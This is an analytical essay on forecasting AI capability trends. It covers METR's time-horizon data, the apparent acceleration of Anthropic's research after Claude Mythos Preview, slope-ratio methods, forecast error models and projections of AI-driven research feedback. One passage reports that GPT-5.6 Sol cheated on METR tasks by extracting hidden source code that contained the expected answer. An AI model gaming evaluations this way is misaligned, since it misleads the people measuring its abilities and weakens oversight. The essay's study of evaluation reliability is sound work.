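The most general part of the paper is a theorem about k S-curves multiplied together, with inflection points at equal distances α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Before the first inflection point, f grows as e^(kx). After the last one, it is within a factor of four of its ceiling. Between the two, according to Ge and colleagues, growth continues exponentially, but with a shrinking base, until the last S-curve levels off.

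Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the growth rate of f is roughly the number of S-curves that have not yet levelled off. It starts at k, falls by one at each inflection point, and ends near zero. If five technologies each contribute 0.07 to a total growth rate of 0.35, the product doubles every two years. The doubling time rises to 3.3 years once two have levelled off, and to ten years once four have. On a logarithmic scale the curve flattens throughout, and a plot of growth rates would show the slowdown well before the last technology levelled off.

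A fixed set of staggered S-curves can therefore look exponential over a short stretch, but not over its whole course. Growth stays exponential only if new technologies join as old ones level off, as in Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, or if the later ones are stronger. In METR's data since 2024, the growth rate held steady or rose, whereas a dwindling set of technologies would have made it fall.

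### What survives of the case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues are right that the record alone cannot exclude a plateau. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to METR's task results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. On average, an exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027. A curve with a ceiling almost never reached one month. The later measurements rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours, but the ceiling could still be as low as three and a half weeks.

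The data cannot provide a reason to expect the ceiling soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* groups the Pennsylvania forecast with other cases in which experts announced a plateau too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, as did the *World Energy Outlook* for additions of solar power. The essay suggests that anyone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For AI progress since 2019, that means roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of an end within two.

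The default assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about the process behind a trend, so it is less reliable when the forecaster does. In late 2002, clock speeds had been rising for 31 years, so the same rule gave about a 6% chance that growth would end within two years. Growth was about to slow sharply, and people who knew about leakage and heat had good reason to expect that. Astral Codex Ten likewise puts knowledge of the process first, and asks anyone who predicts a plateau in AI to say what will cause it.

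The Pennsylvania paper's conditional claim holds up best. If growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, it will slow when they stop coming, so anyone who extends the exponential is implicitly forecasting more breakthroughs. Computing after 2004 is an example. Clock speed had been one of several factors that multiplied together, and when it levelled off, the cost of computation kept falling, but at less than half the previous rate.

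## Finding out why a curve has bent

Engineers foresaw the end of rising clock speeds because they understood what would cause it. Forecasters need the same kind of knowledge when a curve bends upward. A statistical test can establish that growth sped up, but without knowing why, they can't tell whether the faster growth will last or the old rate will resume from a higher level.

### Four checks on a cause

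A cause has to come long enough before the bend to have had its effect. An AI model can only help to build its successors, so forecasters need to find out when the company's own researchers began to use it, which is often weeks or months before the public can.

Forecasters should also check whether an input such as computing power or staff rose once or has kept growing faster. Suppose training compute, the computing power used to build a model, doubles every six months, and each doubling adds 4 points to an index. The index then rises 8 points a year. If a company suddenly uses four times as much training compute as its old schedule implied, it gains an extra 8 points at once. If its later models also use four times as much as the old schedule implied, they follow a parallel line 8 points higher. The slope rises only if training compute starts to double more often.

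If a curve bends because the technology itself has changed, the bend should eventually appear at several developers and on many kinds of task. A bend at one company may only mean that it is catching up with its rivals. A total can also bend when none of its parts does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company starts with ten times the revenue of another, and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year respectively, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

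The most direct check is to wait for more data. After a one-off jump, new points follow a higher line parallel to the old one, whereas after a lasting increase in the growth rate they rise further above that parallel line over time. If an index used to rise by 14 points a year and the rate has doubled, a model released six months after the jump should be 7 points above the parallel line. If scores are accurate to about 3 points, that gap is large enough to detect.

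### The slope ratio of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026), a long account of its tests, introduced a way to measure whether Anthropic's progress had sped up.

The researchers scored about 300 models on the AECI, using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. They kept the best-scoring configuration of each Anthropic model and dropped any model that hadn't beaten all the company's earlier ones. They fitted a straight line on each side of a break date and calculated the ratio of the two slopes. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3 when they placed the break at each of the three previous models in turn.

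The range is wide because there was little data after the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line is fitted to two models released two months apart. One extra point on Mythos Preview's score would raise the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one by about 0.4.

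The score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic estimated the margin of error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Samples that overlap this much tend to understate the uncertainty.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and compared both models with the old trend. The line it fitted through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, within the usual scatter, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate.

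A single jump of 5.8 points, with no change in the underlying rate, would give a slope ratio of about 2 with the break at Opus 4.5 and about 3.6 with the break at Opus 4.6, which is close to the published figures. So in April the slope ratio showed that Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, but it could not show that Anthropic had begun to improve its models faster.

### Rival explanations of the jump

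At least four explanations fitted the data in April, and they led to different expectations.

| Explanation | Where Opus 4.7 should lie | Where Anthropic's later records should lie |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a larger model | Near the old line | On a parallel line about 6 points higher |
| Anthropic was catching up with rivals | Possibly above the old line | Above it, but rising at the old rate once the company drew level |
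| The choice of benchmarks flattered the model | Depends on the benchmarks | Closer to the old line as harder tests arrive |
| The trend had become faster | Slightly above the old line | Further and further above it |

Model size is the explanation that best fits Opus 4.7's result. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. If that larger size bent the curve, a model of ordinary size would stay on the old trend, as Opus 4.7 did. But Anthropic has not published the models' sizes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that training Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations, which is near the long-run trend for leading models across the industry but could still be well above Anthropic's own trend.

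Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a faster trend than it first seems. If Anthropic's rate had doubled when it released Opus 4.6 in February, a model released in mid-April would have been only 2.6 points above the old line. Opus 4.7's result of 1 point does not rule that out. It also couldn't show much about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks.

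A company that is catching up can show a large slope ratio even if the frontier isn't accelerating. Suppose the best models across all companies improve by a steady 15 points a year. One company falls 4 points behind between March 2024 and October 2025, then makes up the difference over the next year. Its rate rises from 12.5 points a year to 19, a slope ratio of 1.5.

Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models and recalculated the ratio, the size of the bend varied a good deal. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a trend break while it is the newest. Other kinds of test offered little help. METR's time horizon for an early version of Mythos Preview was close to the trend, but too long for the older tasks to measure reliably.

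Anthropic attributed the bend to human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Staff credited Mythos Preview with several major contributions in its first weeks of internal use, but when the company followed up, it found that some were people's ideas that the model had carried out reliably.

Anthropic also pointed out that any AI-driven speed-up in building Mythos Preview would have had to come from earlier models. This timing check is sound, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as the cause. The interviews are stronger evidence because they bear on all the earlier models. However, Anthropic said they were the part of its case it could least substantiate in public, since the details would help competitors.

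### METR's assessment in November

Seven months later, much better evidence was available. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's research and development (R&D) from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

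The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date these models by when most employees gained access. Staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Dating it by internal access while dating earlier models by public release would therefore put it another 1.6 points above the old line.

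METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in the earlier period was already fast, as Epoch AI dates the previous bend in its public index to April 2024.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any change, and 2.9 would mean Anthropic made nearly three years of progress in one. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It said 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising, and its team was not unanimous.

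The unreleased models were most useful for judging whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a lasting change in the growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that the newer internal models could not. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. After a single jump, the ratio should have gradually fallen as new points were added, so the rise is fair evidence of a lasting change. METR also found that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful reading of the data less likely.

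When METR included models from all companies, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poorer guide. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also have raised its ratio, as in the catching-up example. The acceleration therefore seems to extend beyond Anthropic, but the 1.9 figure is specific to one company's models and one company's tests.

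The estimate is also limited to work that people can specify clearly and grade. Kinniment and colleagues found that models still did worse when a task called for judgment.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration at the time of its study, but called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. With the ratio of 1.9, an 80% share means that AI added 0.72 to the rate, and that without it Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. With the ratio of 1.4, the same share would add only 0.32.

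The timing only partly fits this account. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the rate rose in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. For the account to hold, AI must have taken over from those factors during 2026 and kept growth fast. That is possible, since Anthropic's models improved greatly over the year, but AI's effect would have had to grow at about the time the other effects faded. METR had evidence for its view, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons.

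As for inputs, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, however, and that is a separate budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

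software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If we apply that share to METR's figure of 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and R&D compute for 36%.

The two estimates can both be right because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra computing power nor the productivity gain, and the 80% estimate is right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if computing power ran short. With R&D compute fixed, doubling researchers' productivity would raise software progress by only 46%, and doubling progress would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli also assumes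 that Anthropic scaled up R&D compute in proportion, an assumption that could be checked against the company's internal budgets.

Staff surveys offer another estimate, but it depends heavily on how researchers' productivity translates into progress. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview sped up their work about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that doubling the rate of progress would take a speed-up of about 40-fold, because computing power limits how quickly researchers can pursue ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, disputed this calculation and put the requirement at about fivefold. Greenblatt also thought it very unlikely that staff were really working four times as fast.

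Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrived at a figure between the two:

1. Progress comes from better software as well as more training compute. If training compute grows as before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (This holds if software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress.) Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the total speed-up and AI's share of it.
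2. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing merely to hold the new rate. After several months Cotra puts it at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

By October, staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The table shows what each requirement implies for the two surveys if progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed.

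| Speed-up needed to double progress | Rate of progress at a fourfold speed-up (April) | Rate at a 12-fold speed-up (October) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 10-fold (Cotra) | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The October figures cover almost the same range as METR's estimates from benchmarks, but they are weak confirmation. Staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for its results.

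### The August risk report and Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

METR had already questioned how Anthropic tested itself against this kind of threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and judged that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

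The same difficulty arose in the August report, where the estimate was close to the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

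The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the data could not show whether the company's figure was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

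Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the documents to say it had met the threshold. The company based this statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement doesn't confirm METR's estimate of the present rate.

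### Computing power across the industry

Chip sales offer a partial check on inputs that doesn't depend on any AI company. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The logarithmic growth rate of new capacity therefore fell by roughly half, from 1.79 to 0.92. Capability growth sped up over the same years, so the industry's supply of new chips is a poor explanation for it.

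It does not settle the matter for Anthropic. A company that doubled its share of new chips in a year when industry sales grew 2.5-fold would receive five times as many as the year before. Chips also take time to install and use, so models released in 2025 may have benefited from the rapid growth of earlier years.

Slower growth in computing power would also weaken one of Anthropic's safeguards. The company wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that if it detects no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing one. But suppose training compute and software each supply half of progress, and growth in training compute slows by half. Progress should then slow to 75% of its old rate. If AI makes software improve 50% faster, progress returns to its old rate. A forecaster would see a straight line even though AI was already speeding up research.

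### What outsiders can check

| Conclusion | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's old line | The method, using public benchmark scores, but not the AECI scores themselves |
| Anthropic's rate has risen 1.9-fold since October 2025 | Whether later public models fall on the faster line |
| Growth across all developers has risen 1.4-fold | Whether public indices show a similar rise |
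| Training compute does not explain the acceleration | Estimates of chip sales and data centres, but not Anthropic's own training runs |
| AI explains about 80% of the acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It had the right to disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

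Public data do not yet clearly show the acceleration. In June 2026 the record score on Epoch AI's index was still close to its trend since April 2024. If growth across the industry had become 1.4 times as fast, the record score should have been about 3 points higher. That gap is within the margin of error for a single record score, so it does not refute METR. But an outsider with only these data would have no reason to report a new bend.

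Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some of the missing data: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among different uses. The company released a first set of figures and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor them from within the company. Regular figures on computing power would do most to settle the dispute over causes. If the computing power available for experiments rose along with researchers' productivity, Tadepalli's explanation would gain support. If it stayed on its old trend while progress remained twice as fast, METR's larger estimate of AI's share would be easier to believe.

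## Forecasting after an apparent bend

A forecaster usually has to choose a slope before anyone knows whether a bend is real or what caused it. In January 2026, METR's revised doubling times ranged from 196 days for the whole record to 89 days since 2024, and any forecast for the end of the year depended mainly on which doubling time the forecaster used.

The long-run slope uses the most data, so one or two unusual models barely change it. But if growth really has changed, the old slope is wrong by the same amount every year, and the error accumulates. The recent slope avoids that error but is estimated from few points, and forecasters often choose the recent period because it looks steep. A weighted mixture of the two is a compromise, and the right weights depend on how erratic growth is and how long the new trend has lasted.

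### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the improvement was not statistically significant, and treated the logarithm of cost for the other 53 as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent in this model, so the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a line fitted through the whole record.

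The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last costs in that period. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. New shocks over those years contribute σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The total is

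error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of years of data, m. With 20 years of data, uncertainty about the slope becomes the larger source of error only for forecasts more than 20 years ahead, but with two years of data since a break, it does so for forecasts more than two years ahead.

If the forecaster also estimates σ from the same data, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 when m is 5. The errors then follow Student's t-distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

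Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. In each record, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Letting part of each shock carry over into the next year accounted for the difference.

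Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar panels and expected the cost to keep falling by about 10% a year. Allowing for correlation between shocks, they still estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If they had treated the shocks as independent, the same data would have implied a chance of about 1%.

The tests support forecasting from the long-run slope. Forecasts improved as the researchers lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years, by about as much as expected if growth rates never changed. Some of the records contained clear breaks, but these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts on average. The result is less helpful for a technology in which a careful test has already found a break. The method may also look better than it is because the researchers chose technologies that showed significant improvement over their full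 records, and nobody forecasting in the past could have known which ones would.

Fast-improving technologies were also more erratic. On the researchers' fitted line, σ is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If a technology followed this line, doubling its rate from 0.35 to 0.70 would raise its σ from 0.29 to 0.55. An upward bend is therefore a reason to widen the forecast's range as well as raise the forecast.

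### Why a short run gives wide intervals

Suppose σ is 0.2, slightly less than Farmer and Lafond found for transistors, and the forecast is for five years ahead. The table gives the 95% interval as a factor above or below the central forecast, assuming independent shocks.

| Yearly changes since the break | σ known from older data | σ estimated from the new run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
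| 4 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 41,000 |

The last figure is too large to publish because two yearly changes contain almost no information about how much growth usually varies. A forecaster with a short run has to estimate σ from the older record or from similar technologies, and even then the interval is much wider than it would be with 20 years of data.

The same reasoning gives a weight for each slope. Suppose a technology improved at a rate of 0.35 for 20 years and then at 0.55 for two. The recent slope has an error variance of 0.2²/2, or 0.02. The old slope has a sampling variance of 0.002, but if the change is real, it is also off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to its expected squared error. The expected squared error of the combined forecast is smallest when the recent slope has a weight of 0.042/(0.042 + 0.02), or 68%. That weight would be 51% after one year at the new rate and 81% after four.

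These weights assume the change is certain. If there is an even chance that nothing changed, the expected squared gap halves to 0.02, and the weight after two years falls to 52%. The measured gap is also likely to be too large if the forecaster chose the break date by looking at the chart.

Averaging the slopes can produce a middle path that nobody expects. When the slopes represent rival explanations, it's more informative to keep the paths separate and give each a probability. Adding a different forecasting rule is a weaker hedge than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law and found that the two nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

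### One year on from Claude Opus 4.5

METR's revised time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. In one year, that would grow to 19 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours at 131 days, and 92 hours at 89 days.

The starting point is almost as uncertain as the slope. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the 131-day doubling time, those limits give forecasts of 20 and 84 hours, a range nearly as wide as the one between the slowest and fastest slopes.

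A forecaster who wants a single figure should average the number of doublings, not the hours. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on the three rates from slowest to fastest, the average is 2.9 doublings, or 39 hours. Averaging the hours instead gives 46, because the fastest path has too much influence.

The table compares the projections with later results.

| Result | Measured, hours | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
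|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 (5.3–66) | 6.9 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55) | 8.6 | 11 | 15 |
| New task suite, November 2026 | About 40 | 19 | 37 | 92 |

Both spring results were above the fastest projection. But both margins of error included the slowest projection, and METR considers any result above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its possible horizons range from 11 hours to over 270, which includes all three projections for November.

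The November figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. On METR's new tasks, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A 40-hour week is close to the 37 hours projected at the 131-day rate.

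The match is encouraging but loose, because Kinniment and colleagues used a different, more open-ended set of tasks. Growth within the new suite was still fast, but joining the two suites would make growth appear to slow, with 1.7 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, released less than five months apart, and only 1.2 more by the November results. The evidence is good enough to reject the Pennsylvania researchers' logistic forecast, but not to choose confidently between the two faster rates.

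### How forecasters handled the bend

In January, before METR revised its tasks, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast for 2026. She started from the original estimate for Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes. She explained in March that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

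Her median therefore combined the fast and long-run rates, with most of the weight on the long-run rate. If the horizon had doubled every 109 days, the rate METR had then measured for the period since 2024, it would have reached 62 hours by the end of the year. Measured in doublings, her median of 24 hours gives the fast rate a weight of only about one-sixth. Her 80th percentile matches a doubling time of 131 days, which METR published two weeks later as the rate since 2023.

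Cotra decided in March that her forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, half her median forecast for December. She didn't take that number literally and put more weight on the individual results. Of 19 software tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

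Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of tasks METR uses. She also argued that the measure might start to accelerate. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project lasting months often consists of shorter pieces. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore make progress on much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself.

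If 40 hours is right for November and the 3.6-month doubling time continues, the horizon will be about 50 hours at the end of December. That is twice Cotra's January median and half her March guess. She probably gave the recent slope too little weight in January and too much in March after one striking result, though the change of tasks makes both errors uncertain.

Her other forecasts held up better. In her August review, *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, but video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Applying the steeper software slope to every kind of work would have produced worse forecasts than hers.

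In February, a forum post about METR's revision accepted that growth had become roughly twice as fast but predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. If it started at 10% of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would fill the whole budget in two and a half years and could then grow no faster than the total.

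The forecast was worth making because it gave a cause for the slowdown and a date by which it should appear. It also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which AI speeds up its own development. The reported 3.6-month doubling time suggests that the slowdown had not begun by November 2026, but the author's deadline for a full return to the slower rate is 2027.

Another forecaster rejected the trend but later conceded. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that METR's original line had few points and mixed reasoning models with non-reasoning models, whose horizons seemed to have stalled at a few minutes. The post also pointed out that METR's own extrapolation put a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031, too late to support predictions of superintelligence before 2030. In the comments, the forecaster said progress seemed to be slowing.

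A note now at the top of the post reads "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" At the November level and rate, the one-month horizon would arrive in the summer of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in METR's range. The shortage of data points was a fair objection, but it justified wide intervals in both directions, not an expectation of a slowdown. The author had also told commenters that new insights from AI, or METR's results holding up, would change their mind. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions.

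### Extrapolating from faster research

In November 2026, forecasters had to decide whether the growth curve would bend again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% that year.

Cotra expected better models to add to researchers' roughly tenfold speed-up, which would then produce still better models sooner. In her subtitle, she writes that if this acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

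A simple version of this feedback shows why the dates can be so close. Measured in years at the old pace, Anthropic made about two years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, and its pace roughly doubled. If every further two years of progress doubles the pace again, the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, then three months, and the pace becomes infinite within two years. The curve is again a hyperbola, and the formula must fail before that date.

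But if progress gets harder, so that each doubling of the pace needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes one year, the second needs two years of progress at the original pace, but it also takes one year because the pace has doubled. The pace then grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. If each doubling needs three times as much progress as the last, the doublings take 1 year, then 1.5, then 2.25, and the pace's percentage growth rate falls.

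Cotra already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the main disagreement is over whether AI's help will grow fast enough to outweigh that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the feedback into three links and asked what METR's evidence showed about each:

1. Better models supply more research labour. Davidson now considers this link much stronger than before, because about two years' worth of progress had produced a very large gain in labour.
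2. More labour produces more total research, even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson thinks this link only slightly stronger than before.
3. More research produces better models. This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the faster progress did not come from extra effort.

The second link is the weakest because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic's faster progress is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without faster growth in computing, but it does not test the moderate view that computing power limits progress to several times today's pace.

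The table shows how little we can learn about that limit from today's data. In the first model, the speed of research rises with the square root of researchers' speed, which is close to what Cotra assumed. In the second, a fifth of each project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and faster researchers cannot shorten that wait.

| Researchers' speed | Research speed, square root | Research speed, one-fifth waiting |
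|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 5.0 times |

The models give nearly the same result at the speed-up Cotra estimates for today, and the model with a ceiling looks slightly better. Their results differ by a factor of two at the next tenfold step and by a factor of six at the one after. METR said it saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson adds that some better algorithms may work only in larger models, in which case software progress would slow if training compute stopped growing. He concludes that the feedback "could still go either way".

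In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already stopped relying on time horizons alone in August, because nobody knew what horizon would let a company do without human programmers. They preferred to extrapolate the gain in programmers' speed, which is the speed-up minus one. A rise from 1.5 times to 2 times doubles that gain, from 0.5 to 1.

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance of this happening before 2029. In February, a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, had put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. These dates differ more because of assumptions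 about feedback than because of disagreement about past growth.

Forecasters who extrapolate feedback also risk counting it twice. The slope since October 2025 already includes AI's help with research, so a forecast that starts from that slope should add only the further help that better models will give.

### What to state in advance

A forecast should specify its measure and what will replace it if the tests become too easy. Forecasts of the time horizon needed such a rule in 2026, because the best models passed the 16-hour limit in April, months before METR published results from harder tasks.

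A forecast should also list the doubling times it considers, the weight it gives each, and how a given result would change those weights. Suppose a forecaster in late January 2026 had started from Opus 4.5 and given doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. By early April, these rates would have produced 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 doublings. Mythos Preview's estimate of 17.4 hours was 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.5's. If the combined error of the two estimates was about 0.8 of a doubling, Bayes' rule would raise the weight on the fastest rate to 35% and cut the weight on the slowest to 16%.

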